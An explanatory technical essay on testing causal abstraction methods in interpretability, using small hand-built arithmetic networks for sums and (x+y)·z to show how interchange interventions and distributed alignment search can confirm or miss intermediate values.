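# Small arithmetic networks as test cases for causal abstraction methods

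## What it means to test a network for a known intermediate value

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to identify the steps those layers carry out. Many of its methods lead to a claim that a network computes a certain intermediate value and stores it in a certain place. Causal abstraction is a theory that gives such claims an exact meaning by comparing the network with a short, readable algorithm. The claim holds if changing the value inside the network has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value inside the algorithm.

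Nobody can look up whether such a claim about a large language model is right. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out that judging an explanation often requires comparing it with the model's true reasoning process, which is typically unknown for complex models. A method could therefore fail often without its users noticing. To measure how often it fails, researchers need networks whose workings they already know at least in part.

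Small arithmetic networks have a short list of candidate intermediate values. A network that computes x + y + z might plausibly hold seven values along the way: the three inputs, the three pairwise sums and the total. A line of code computes each of them for every input. The list is not strictly complete, because any algorithm can be padded with endless useless steps, as Pîslar and colleagues note, but it is short enough to test item by item. No such list exists for the values a network might compute when it judges whether a sentence is sarcastic.

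### The terms, on one sum

A *causal model* is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this definition for both algorithms and networks, which makes the two comparable. The algorithm "add x and y, then add z" has five variables: the inputs x, y and z, the partial sum S = x + y, and the output S + z. S is its only *intermediate variable*, meaning a variable that is neither an input nor an output. In a network, the variables are the units, and the weights and activation functions supply the rules.

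A *site* is the part of a network's activations that an experimenter intervenes on. It can be a single unit, a group of units, a whole layer, or a subspace of a layer. An *alignment* is a proposed match between the algorithm's variables and sites in the network. In its strict form, each variable is matched to a group of units that doesn't overlap with any other group, and a map translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Units that match no variable go into a leftover group, which is left out of the comparison.

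In a simple example, a network has two hidden units. The first equals x + y, the second equals z, and the output adds them. The algorithm's variable S, which also equals x + y, is aligned with the first unit. An *interchange intervention* runs a *base input* while holding one variable in the algorithm, or one site in the network, at the value it takes on a second input, the *source input*. If the base is (2, 3, 4), with output 9, and the source is (6, 1, 7), with output 14, the intervention changes S from 5 to 7 and the algorithm's output becomes 7 + 4 = 11. In the network, the first unit also changes from 5 to 7, and the output is again 11.

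The output of 11 is informative because every other candidate for what the site carries would have produced a different number. The output would have been 13 if the site carried only x, 7 if it carried only y, and 12 if it carried only z. It would have been 16 for x + z, 10 for y + z, and 14 for the total x + y + z. If the site had no influence, the output would have stayed at 9.

A second network could have a single hidden unit equal to x + y + z, and so never compute S. It gives the same outputs as the two-unit network on every possible input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Swapping its hidden unit gives 14. Training a network on sums determines which outputs it gives, but not whether it computes them like one of these two networks or in some other way.

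One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers run many and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA: the share of base and source pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after matching interventions. For a set D of pairs (b, s), a network N and an algorithm A,

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; site ← s) = A(b; S ← s) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs in D and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A network can answer every question correctly and still fall short on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network with two true-or-false inputs that is right on all four combinations. With two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs there are 32 interventions to try. Network and algorithm disagree on six of them, which makes an IIA of 81.25%.

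An IIA score means little without knowing what a wrong site would score. If x, y and z are random digits from 0 to 9, a site with no influence on the output still agrees with the algorithm in 6.7% of pairs, because the two partial sums are sometimes equal. A site that holds the finished total agrees in the 10% of pairs where both inputs have the same z. In a task with a yes-or-no answer, these sites would often score around half, which is another reason to prefer tasks with numerical answers. The choice of test pairs matters just as much. If both inputs in every pair had the same z, the network with the single hidden unit would score 100%, and the experimenter would report a partial sum that the network does not compute.

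*Constructive abstraction* is the exact relation that IIA approximates. Each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network variables, and all matching interventions agree. The digit sum has 1,000 inputs, so there are a million base and source pairs for S, and a computer can try them all. If two inputs leave identical activations at a site but have different partial sums, no map from activations to S exists, so we can rule out the relation without running a swap. In larger networks researchers test a sample of pairs. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tried but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

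A *probe* is a classifier or regression trained to read a value from a network's activations without intervening on them. Its success shows that the value can be recovered at a site, but not whether the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a three-number sum like the one used here.

### Swapping a direction instead of a unit

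So far one unit has held S alone, but a trained network may spread S across several units. If we rotate the two-unit network's hidden layer so that the first unit holds 0.8S − 0.6z and the second holds 0.6S + 0.8z, the network still adds perfectly when its output is 0.2 times the first unit plus 1.4 times the second. Swapping the first unit's value between the two example inputs gives 8.96, and swapping the second's gives 14.04. Rounded, these are the untouched answer and the source's answer, so someone testing one unit at a time would conclude that the first unit does nothing and the second holds the total. S is still encoded in the network, along a direction that combines both units.

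A *distributed interchange intervention* swaps such a direction. Write h for the layer's activations on the base input and h′ for those on the source input. The intervention replaces h with

h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h).

R is a matrix with one row per unit and k orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the difference between the source and base values by Rᵀ gives the difference along each chosen direction. Multiplying that result by R converts it back into a change in the units. The component perpendicular to the columns keeps its base value. In the rotated network, R is the single column (0.8, 0.6). The layer is (1.6, 6.2) on the base input and (1.4, 9.8) on the source input. The difference along R is 2, which matches the change from S = 5 to S = 7. The base layer therefore becomes (3.2, 7.4), and the output is 11.

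In a trained network nobody knows R in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds it by gradient descent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method to replace a brute-force search through groups of units. For each pair of inputs the algorithm supplies a target, such as the 11 above, and training adjusts R to minimise

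L(R) = Σ CE( N(b; R ← s), A(b; S ← s) ),

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how little probability the network gives to the target output. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, as does the algorithm. Only R changes.

The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of columns, k. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried a range of values for k on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest usually did best. However, a larger k does not guarantee success. When k equals the width of the layer, the swap replaces the entire layer, and the rotated network outputs 14.

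Because R is fitted, its score on the pairs used to fit it is inflated. The tables in the original DAS work show IIA on training data. Chang and colleagues follow the better practice of keeping separate sets of pairs for fitting, choosing settings and final scoring.

### What the experimenter knows beforehand

Test networks differ in how much anyone knows about them before the test starts, and there are three grades of such knowledge.

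Often only the function is known. Someone trains a network on sums, confirms that its answers are right, and has no independent record of its steps. Most arithmetic test cases are of this sort:

- GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned to add three numbers;
- the recurrent network, a network that processes its input step by step, which Chang and colleagues trained on four-bit binary addition;
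- the six-layer transformers that Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, trained from scratch on modular arithmetic.

Pretrained Llama ranks slightly lower still. It answers 82% of month-addition questions correctly when the offset is within a year, so even its outputs only roughly match the intended function. The three-number network of 2021 belongs here too, as a thought experiment about a network that adds correctly by an unknown method.

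A negative result is hard to interpret with these networks. If a search finds no partial sum, the network may not form one, or it may form one somewhere the search didn't cover. Merin first locates the value with DAS, then judges other tests against that location. This is sensible, but any error in the DAS location will also affect how the other tests are judged.

The claim that a network computes a given intermediate value is much stronger when a person has written the weights, because the mechanism is then known. Geiger and colleagues (2025) show the contrast on a single task, deciding whether two pairs of shapes match in the same way, both equal or both unequal. They first set the weights by hand so that four units carry the comparison of the first pair and four others carry the comparison of the second. Code then confirms that the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention.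 When they train the same architecture on the same task, they report that looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Two hand-built networks for (x + y)·z also have known mechanisms, as does a small counterexample to probing from 2021. Hand-built networks are less realistic, however. A person who writes weights tends to give each value its own separate place, so a method that succeeds there has not been tested on the less orderly arrangements that training produces.

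A middle option is to train the network to store a chosen variable in a chosen place. An introductory post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this procedure, called interchange intervention training. The network is trained on both ordinary sums and swapped runs, with the algorithm supplying the correct answer for each. If the swap at a chosen unit should yield 14, training penalises any other output. Gradient descent sets the weights, as in any other network, but the experimenter decides where S should be stored. Training may only partly succeed, so the experimenter still has to measure how reliably S is stored there.

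### Two ways to be wrong

A network can pass a test for a variable it does not compute. This happened above because the carelessly sampled pairs shared a value of z. It can also happen when the search method is very flexible. In the 2023 experiments, DAS raised the IIA of frozen random networks that could not do the task, once their hidden layers were far larger than the input.

The opposite error is to miss a variable that the network does compute, as the unit-by-unit search did with the rotated sum. Geiger and colleagues found an example in a network trained on the paired-equality task. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of units had an IIA of 0.60 for the two comparisons, while DAS reached 1.00 on the same task. Anyone who saw only the brute-force result would have concluded that the network solved the task some other way. A search can also miss a variable because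 it tests the wrong layer or too small a subspace, or because the network encodes the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate.

Searching more sites, with more dimensions, makes a method less likely to miss a variable but more likely to construct one that the network never had. A single IIA score cannot show how a method balances these two risks. Measuring that requires testing it on networks known to compute S and networks known not to. Merin reports, in separate columns, how often a test gives a positive result where the value is computed or used and how often it does so where the value is not.

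## A network that adds three numbers

The three-number sum began as a teaching example. Geiger and colleagues used it in 2021 to introduce causal abstraction analysis, their procedure for proposing an alignment and testing it with interchange interventions. In the paper's real experiment, they tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, follows the steps of a logical algorithm when it classifies how two English sentences are related. They report no training or scores for the addition network in the main text. They suppose that such a network exists and passes every test, then explain what would follow. An appendix contains a concrete network and a proof.

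The example is small enough to check by hand, and the tests support somewhat less than the paper concludes from them.

### The hypothesis and its test

The network, N₊, receives three vectors that represent the digits x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The algorithm, C₊, computes the partial sum S₁ = x + y, copies z into a variable w, and adds S₁ and w. The copy gives the algorithm a variable to match with whatever part of the hidden layer carries z. The hypothesis is that N₊ holds x + y at a site L₁ and z at a site L₂, and combines the two to produce its answer.

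Write a = (x, y, z) for the base input and a′ = (x′, y′, z′) for the source input. The test for L₁ is the equation

N₊(a; L₁ ← a′) = C₊(a; S₁ ← a′) = x′ + y′ + z.

The left side is the network's output after an interchange intervention at L₁, and the equation must hold for all 1,000,000 ordered pairs of inputs. A similar equation, with target x + y + z′, tests whether L₂ carries z.

The paper's worked example uses the base (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source (4, 5, 6), with output 15. The intervention raises S₁ from 3 to 9, so the algorithm's output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network passes on this pair if it also outputs 12 after the swap at L₁.

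This pair is poor evidence for x + y in particular. All three digits rise by 3 between base and source, so a site that carries x + z or y + z would also produce 12. The introductory post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the same network with the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), where the target is 14 and no other candidate gives that number.

Running all million pairs removes such coincidences and takes little compute. The language experiment took far more. Geiger and colleagues tested 14 variables of the logical algorithm on 11 layers of BERT, and each of the 154 combinations took 1.15 hours on average.

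### What a wrong site scores

When a network's output is the sum of its sites' contributions, a swap at one site changes the output by the change in that site's contribution. We can therefore predict how each wrong candidate would score as a site for x + y.

| What the site contributes | Output for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6) | Agreement with C₊ over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
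| x + y | 12 | 14 | 100% |
| x + z | 12 | 13 | 6.7% |
| y + z | 12 | 12 | 6.7% |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 | 10% |
| x | 9 | 12 | 10% |
| y | 9 | 11 | 10% |
| z | 9 | 10 | 5.5% |
| nothing | 6 | 9 | 6.7% |

The bottom row is the floor for a site with no effect. Swapping such a site leaves the output at x + y + z, while the target is x′ + y′ + z. The two agree exactly when x′ + y′ = x + y. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, one sums to 0, two sum to 1, and so on up to ten that sum to 9. The counts then fall again to one pair that sums to 18. Two independent draws therefore have the same sum with probability

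(1² + 2² + … + 9² + 10² + 9² + … + 2² + 1²) / 100² = 670 / 10,000 = 6.7%.

The digits z and z′ don't matter here, so an inert site agrees with the algorithm on 67,000 of the million pairs.

A site that carries z does slightly worse than a site that does nothing. It agrees with the algorithm only when x + y + z′ = x′ + y′ + z. These are two independent sums of three digits, and they are equal in 55,252 of the million pairs. A site that carries x alone reaches 10%, because it is right whenever y′ = y. Small differences near the floor are therefore weak evidence of which site is closer to holding the partial sum.

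The simplest remedy is to drop the pairs in which the partial sums are equal. In all of the remaining 933,000 pairs, the target differs from the network's ordinary answer, so an inert site scores zero. In their work on BERT, Geiger and colleagues similarly computed success rates only from experiments with a change in the output label. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of language models, also uses only input pairs for which a successful swap changes the answer.

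### A proof for one concrete network

A perfect score on every pair is a result about outputs. To connect it with the theory, the 2021 paper uses constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern had proposed this in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) as the cleanest of several ways to relate a detailed causal model to a simpler one. The 2021 paper's appendix builds a particular N₊ and argues that C₊ is a constructive abstraction of it.

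This network represents each digit with ten input units, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. The weight from the unit for 7 is 7, the weight from the unit for 4 is 4, and so on, so a hidden unit that receives the units for x and y holds x + y. There are three hidden units:

- H₁ holds x + y, and the output unit adds it with weight 1.
- H₂ holds z, and the output unit adds it with weight 1.
- H₃ also holds x + y, but its output weight is 0.

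The natural alignment matches S₁ with H₁ and w with H₂, and puts H₃ in the leftover group. The proof then needs three facts.

Every combination of values for the algorithm's variables must correspond to some state of the network. This includes combinations that never arise in an ordinary run, such as x = 1, y = 2 and S₁ = 9. We get the corresponding state by encoding 1 and 2 in the input units and setting H₁ to 9.

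Every permitted intervention on the algorithm must also have a counterpart in the network. A permitted intervention always fixes the three inputs and may also fix S₁, w or the output. Fixing S₁ at 9 corresponds to fixing H₁ at 9, and the other variables work the same way.

Finally, matching interventions on the network and the algorithm must give matching results. If we fix H₁ at s, the network outputs s + z. If we fix H₂ at t, it outputs x + y + t, and if we fix both, it outputs s + t. The algorithm gives the same three results. H₁ only takes the 19 values from 0 to 18, so we can cover all million pairs of inputs in 19,000 runs by trying each value on each of the 1,000 inputs.

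The published appendix mistakenly matches S₁ with H₃ and w with H₁. With the printed weights, swapping H₃ in the worked example leaves the output at 6, because the output does not depend on H₃. Over all pairs, the printed site for S₁ would score 6.7%, exactly the floor. This looks like a numbering error, and the alignment above corrects it. The error shows why it is worth running the swaps even on a network with known weights.

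There is a gap in the main text too. Geiger and colleagues write that once L₁ and L₂ have each passed their own test, there are no other interventions on C₊ left to try. But an experimenter can also set S₁ and w together, from different sources, and separate tests don't settle what happens then. Suppose a network has two units A and C that both hold x + y, two units B and D that both hold z, and the output

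A + B + (A − C)(B − D).

On ordinary inputs the last term is zero, and it stays zero if we swap only A or only B, so each site passes on all million pairs when swapped alone. If we swap both in the worked example, the algorithm gives 9 + 6 = 15 and the network gives 15 + 6 × 3 = 33. The formal definition includes joint interventions, so this mismatch counts as a failure. The appendix network also passes under joint interventions once S₁ and w have the right units.

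### Probes and gradients on the same task

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions partly because they found existing tools flawed. They used a second addition network to show a problem with probes. This network represents each digit by the number itself. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, respectively.

The network's output comes entirely from the unit that already holds the total of x, y and z. A probe on the x + y unit needs no training, because the unit's value is the partial sum. A probe on the z unit also recovers z without error. An analyst with only these probe results would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the network adds x and y and then adds z.

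Swapping hidden values between inputs shows this. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the hidden layer is (3, 6, 3), and on the source input (4, 5, 6) it is (9, 15, 6). Replacing the x + y unit's 3 with 9 leaves the output at 6 instead of changing it to 12. Replacing the z unit's 3 with 6 also leaves the output at 6. Replacing the total unit's 6 with 15 changes the output to 15.

In a densely connected network, the activations at L₁ may also depend on z and correlate with it, so a probe can read z there. If L₁ still passes every swap test for x + y, the information about z there does not affect the answer.

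The 2021 paper is kinder to integrated gradients, a method that assigns each unit a share of the credit for an output. The method moves from a baseline, often all zeros, to the actual input in a straight line. It averages how strongly the output responds to the unit along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the unit. For a function F, an input v and a baseline b, the credit for unit i is

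(vᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αv + (1 − α)b)/∂vᵢ dα.

Geiger and colleagues point out that each derivative in this formula is the limit of a small intervention on the unit. Integrated gradients therefore measure a causal effect, which a probe doesn't. However, they don't provide a direct comparison with an algorithm.

When the appendix network is given (1, 2, 3) and the baseline is zeros, the unit for x + y and the unit for z both have the value 3 and get a credit of 3. Their roles still differ. Replacing the x + y unit's value with its value on (4, 5, 6) makes the output 12, while doing the same for the z unit makes it 9. Someone who collected credits over many inputs would eventually see the difference, because each credit in this network equals the unit's value.

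Even that fails with multiplication. If a network multiplies a unit p = x + y by a unit q = z, the credit for p is p · ∫ αq dα = pq/2, and the credit for q is the same on every input. Swapping in source values does distinguish the units. On (1, 2, 3), the output changes from 9 to 27 when p takes its source value and to 18 when q does.

### Stored inputs pass every partial-sum test

So interchange interventions can rule out a site that merely correlates with x + y, but it is less clear what they show when a site passes.

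A network can add three numbers with a hidden layer that only copies the inputs. Three hidden units hold x, y and z, and the output unit does all the addition. Let L₁ be the x and y units together, and let L₂ be the z unit. In the worked example, swapping L₁ turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, so the network passes the test.

It passes on every other pair too. After the swap, the layer is in exactly the state that the input (x′, y′, z) would have produced. If everything later in the network depends only on this layer, the output must be the same as the network's ordinary output for that input. For a network that adds correctly, this is x′ + y′ + z, which is the target. The perfect IIA therefore follows from the network's accuracy alone.

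The same argument shows that the y and z units are a site for y + z, and that the x and z units are a site for x + z. Three algorithms that add the numbers in different orders therefore all score 100% on the same layer.

One might suspect that the site is too generous, since it contains two numbers where the partial sum is only one. But restricting the swap to a single direction doesn't help. Take the direction R = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and write Δx for x′ − x and Δy for y′ − y. The distributed interchange intervention then adds

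R Rᵀ(h′ − h) = (½(Δx + Δy), ½(Δx + Δy), 0)

to the base layer. The output rises by Δx + Δy, which takes it from x + y + z to x′ + y′ + z. In the worked example the change is (3, 3, 0), so the layer again becomes (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12. The directions (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, 1)/√2 pass for y + z and x + z in the same way.

On most pairs this swap produces a state that no input could produce. With (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), the layer becomes (3.5, 5.5, 5), but no digit puts 3.5 in the x unit. The output is still 14, because the last step is a plain sum. A network with a less regular last step, such as one that had memorised an answer for each combination of digits, might fail this test even if it passes when we swap the two units whole.

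We can work out exactly which values pass. Let the candidate value be v₁x + v₂y + v₃z, and swap along the direction v/|v|. The output changes by the change in the candidate, multiplied by

(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) / (v₁² + v₂² + v₃²).

The test succeeds on all pairs when this ratio is 1. If every weight is 0 or 1, each weight equals its own square, so the ratio is 1. All seven values on the list of plausible candidates, from single digits to the total, have weights of this kind.

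It also covers values that nobody would put on the list. The weights ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ sum to 1, and so do their squares. An algorithm could therefore compute (2x + 2y − z)/3 and (x + y + 4z)/3 separately, then add them. In the worked example, the first quantity rises from 1 to 4 while the second stays at 5, so the target is 9. The swap changes the layer to (3, 4, 2), which also sums to 9. This algorithm would score 100% over the full million pairs, the same as C₊.

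### A causal role rather than a moment of computation

Geiger and colleagues overstate what a successful test shows. They write that at L₁ the vectors for x and y "are composed to form a neural representation with content x+y". But in the copying network, L₁ passes every test without composing x and y, which are added only in the output unit.

The defence is that constructive abstraction is a claim about the role a site plays, and leaves open when the network does the addition. The Stanford AI Lab post concludes that the site plays the same causal role in the network as S₁ plays in the algorithm. This is true in the copying network, because setting the x and y units to 4 and 5 affects the rest of the network as a partial sum of 9 would.

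Geiger and colleagues (2025) break a constructive abstraction into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For the copying network, we first merge the x unit and the y unit into a single variable with 100 values, one for each pair of digits. We then merge the pairs that have the same sum, so that (4, 5) and (3, 6) both count as 9, which leaves 19 values. With this second merge, the experimenter adds x and y as part of the map from activations to values of S₁.

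We may merge (4, 5) with (3, 6) only if the rest of the network responds to them in the same way. Passing the test therefore shows that the answer depends on x and y at this site only through their sum. But this is true in any network that adds correctly, even if the site holds separate copies of x and y.

How much of the computation the map may do is an old problem in the philosophy of computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, a rock can be said to run a word processor, and philosophers have used such "triviality arguments" to demand stricter criteria. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction as such a criterion, because the mapping must also give the right results under interventions. They allow the map to do some of the computing. In their main example, the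 algorithm has a variable for whether two inputs are equal, and the network has two units that hold the positive part of the difference in each direction. Neither unit alone is enough to determine whether the inputs are equal, so the map compares the two values.

The 2021 proof for BERT goes further by using a lookup table as its map. The table assigns each example's activation at the site the value that the logical algorithm computes for that example. Such a table could hide any amount of computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser limits on the mapping may lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They also note that one can divide the same system into different sets of variables, with different interventions counting as basic. The rival partial sums in the copying layer are a simple example.

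The defence works when a researcher wants to predict what the network will do if someone edits the partial sum, because the prediction depends on the partial sum's causal role and not on when the addition happens. But a researcher who reports that the network "first adds x and y" is making a claim about order, and that claim is false of the copying network even though it passes every test.

Evidence about order has to come from the rest of the layer. In the appendix network, the inputs (4, 5, 3) and (3, 6, 3) leave all three hidden units in the same state, so the network must have combined x and y by then. In the copying network, they leave different states, and we can still swap x by itself, which turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 2, 3) and gives 9. This second result is less conclusive, because a network might compute x + y and also keep the separate digits. To deal with this in one test on a language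 model, Merin removes the directions that carry copies of the two addends before testing for their sum. Changing the task to (x + y)·z can also help, because x + z and y + z are then no longer useful steps towards the answer. The order is harder to establish in a trained network, such as the GPT-2 small of Pîslar and colleagues, than in one with handwritten weights.

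## Two hand-built networks for (x+y)·z

An algorithm for x + y + z can start equally well with x + y, x + z or y + z, and a layer that stores the three inputs passes the test for all three sums. The task (x + y)·z has fewer sensible routes. The *sum-first* route adds x and y, then multiplies by z. The *product-first* route computes x·z and y·z, then adds them. Both give the same answer on every input, but only the sum-first route has S = x + y as an intermediate variable.

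Two small networks, each built to follow one of the routes, show how well interchange interventions can tell the routes apart. The networks are constructed examples, not published results, and their weights are simple enough to check every number by hand. Every unit in them mixes several quantities, whereas each variable has four units to itself in the hand-built network for paired equality, which Geiger also presents in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*.

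### The sum-first network

A unit that only adds weighted inputs cannot multiply, so the network needs a nonlinear step. Squaring is enough, because for any two numbers p and q

p·q = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4.

The sum-first network applies this identity to S and z. It has two hidden units, which receive

u = S + z and v = S − z.

Each unit squares its input, and the output unit computes (u² − v²)/4, which equals S·z. The experimenter intervenes on u and v before the units square them.

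The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the layer is (6, 0) and the output is 36/4 = 9. On the source, the layer is (15, 3) and the output is (225 − 9)/4 = 54. A swap at a site should give 9 · 3 = 27 if the site carries S, 30 if it carries x·z, 33 if it carries y·z, and 54 if it carries the finished answer. If the site has no influence, the output should stay at 9. The target happens to be 18 for x alone, y alone and z alone.

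Swapping u alone changes the layer to (15, 0) and the output to 225/4 = 56.25. Swapping v alone gives (6, 3) and an output of 6.75. Neither output is on the list. An experimenter who tested one unit at a time would find no variable in the layer, even though the network computes S by design.

The average of the two units, (u + v)/2, equals the partial sum S, and half their difference equals z. To change only S, we therefore swap the component along (1, 1)/√2. The units change by 9 and 3 from base to source. The component of that change along this direction adds 6 to each unit, so the layer becomes (12, 6) and the output is (144 − 36)/4 = 27. The swap gives the correct output on every pair because it always sets S to its source value and leaves z unchanged.

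Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with a similar example, a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs and whose weights rotate those inputs by 20 degrees. In the sum-first network, the rotation is 45 degrees, combined with a change of scale and a reflection.

### The product-first network passes the same test

The product-first network applies the squaring identity twice, once to x and z and once to y and z. Its four hidden units receive

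a = x + z, b = x − z, c = y + z, d = y − z,

and its output is (a² − b² + c² − d²)/4. The first two squares contribute x·z and the last two contribute y·z. No unit receives both x and y, and the network combines them only when the output unit adds the finished products. (Units a and c do hold x + z and y + z, but only as a by-product of multiplying with squares.)

On the base (1, 2, 3), the layer is (4, −2, 5, −1) and the output is (16 − 4 + 25 − 1)/4 = 9. On the source (4, 5, 6), it is (10, −2, 11, −1) and the output is 54. Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The units change by 6, 0, 6 and 0 between the inputs, and the component along this direction adds 3 to each unit. The layer becomes (7, 1, 8, 2), and the output is

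(49 − 1 + 64 − 4)/4 = 27.

This is the target for S. The same holds for every pair of inputs, because a + b + c + d is always 2(x + y). The swap adds half the change in S to x and the other half to y, leaves both copies of z unchanged, and so always produces S′·z, where S′ is the source's partial sum. The test for x + y therefore has an IIA of 100%, even though the network never adds x to y before multiplying.

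Swapping both variables of the sum-first algorithm together does not reveal the difference either. The direction (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 carries z and is perpendicular to the direction for S. If S comes from (4, 5, 6) and z comes from (6, 1, 7), the algorithm gives 9 · 7 = 63. The network's layer becomes (11, −3, 12, −2), and its output is also 63. The sum-first algorithm passes every test, whether one variable is swapped or both.

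We can see why by writing the output in different terms. Let z₁ be the copy of z that the network stores in a and b, and z₂ the copy in c and d. Then the output is

x·z₁ + y·z₂ = (x + y)·(z₁ + z₂)/2 + (x − y)·(z₁ − z₂)/2.

On an ordinary input the two copies are equal, so the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the sum-first one. A swap of S or z that changes both copies in the same way keeps the last term at zero. An intervention can therefore reveal how the network calculates only if it makes the copies differ.

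Trained networks show the same ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They compared two rival algorithms with every group of units in the network. Both algorithms reached a perfect IIA, each at more than one site. The variables in these algorithms are true or false, but the ambiguity can also arise with numerical variables. The product-first network has numerical variables and passes the test on all million pairs of digits, yet the sum-first account of it is still wrong about the order of the steps.

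### Swaps that separate the two networks

The product-first network also passes tests that the sum-first network cannot pass, such as replacing x alone. On the same two inputs, the target is (4 + 2) · 3 = 18. In the product-first network, x lies along (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Swapping the component along this direction changes the layer to (7, 1, 5, −1), and the output is (49 − 1 + 25 − 1)/4 = 18.

Another is to replace x·z alone, which should change the answer to 4 · 6 + 2 · 3 = 30. This takes no rotation. Replacing a and b with their source values gives the layer (10, −2, 5, −1), and the output is (100 − 4 + 25 − 1)/4 = 30. The copies of z now differ, with 6 in the first pair of units and 3 in the second, and the extra term raises the output from 27 to 30.

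We can show that the sum-first network fails these tests without searching through directions. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (5, 4, 6) have the same partial sum and the same z, so both set its layer to (15, 3). Any swap at that layer must therefore have the same effect with either source. But when x alone changes, the target is 18 for the first source and (5 + 2) · 3 = 21 for the second. When x·z changes, the targets are 30 and 36. The network must therefore get at least one answer in each pair wrong.

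This argument covers every possible swap at the layer, including nonlinear ones, and we can also calculate the highest IIA any of them could reach. For the x test, a swap can always be right when the base has z = 0, because the target is then 0. Otherwise it has to produce (x′ + y)·z from the two partial sums alone. Over all pairs of digits, the best guess is right in 1,330 out of 10,000 cases. The ceiling is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.133, or 22.0%. A similar count for x·z, which must also account for both values of z, gives 9.4%.

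| Variable swapped | Target for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) | Score of an inert site | Sum-first network | Product-first network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 27 | 16.0% | 100%, along (1, 1)/√2 | 100%, along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 |
| x | 18 | 19.0% | at most 22.0% with any swap | 100%, along (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 |
| x·z | 30 | 5.7% | at most 9.4% with any swap | 100%, by swapping a and b |

An experimenter who tested only the variables of the sum-first hypothesis would see 100% in both networks. The product-first network also passes the tests for the product-first algorithm, which the sum-first network fails. A perfect score for S is therefore evidence that a network computes the sum first only if that network has failed the product-first tests.

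The choice of where to look for x also matters. In the 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues checked whether each variable that DAS had found was a single quantity or a bundle of stored inputs. They did this by keeping the first rotation fixed and learning a second one inside the subspace it had selected. In BERT, one site appeared to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Using the second rotation, they found that part of this site encoded the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the site was a data structure holding two words rather than a representation of the relation between them.

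Whether this check exposes the product-first network depends on which subspace the first search returns. The plane spanned by (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) passes the test for S, and a second rotation inside it would find x. The single direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 also passes, but it cannot be split. Someone who found that direction first would conclude that the network had combined x and y into one indivisible sum. Searching the whole layer for x is safer. Geiger and colleagues also ran a whole-layer search on their network for paired equality, and a variable for the identity of the first object scored between 0.49 and 0.55, where guessing scores about 0.5. Their finding that this network represents equality itself therefore has better support than the second rotation alone would give it.

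### A product cannot be swapped out of stored inputs

The x test and the x·z test provide different evidence. A third network could store x, y and z in this layer and do all the arithmetic in later layers. It would pass the test for S by the same stored-inputs argument as for plain addition, and it would pass the test for x because x has its own unit. Passing the x test therefore shows only that the network has not yet merged x with y at this layer. Later layers might still add them before multiplying.

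The x·z test is stricter. Suppose the later layers compute (X + Y)·Z from whatever three numbers X, Y and Z they receive. A linear swap replaces the stored inputs with weighted mixtures of base and source values, so X + Y and Z are each a linear form, meaning a weighted sum of the six digits. The output is the product of two linear forms, and to pass the test it would have to equal

x′·z′ + y·z

for all digits. Both expressions are quadratic, so if they agree on ten values of every variable, they must be the same polynomial.

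The expression x′z′ + yz is not a product of two linear forms. Suppose it were, and call the forms L and M. Setting x′ and z′ to zero leaves yz, so one form contains y but not z, and the other contains z but not y. Let L be the one with y. Setting y and z to zero leaves x′z′, so x′ appears in one form and z′ in the other. If x′ is in L, then L·M contains a term in y·z′. If x′ is in M, it contains a term in y·x′. Nothing cancels these terms, and x′z′ + yz has neither, so no linear swap in this layer has the same effect as swapping x·z.

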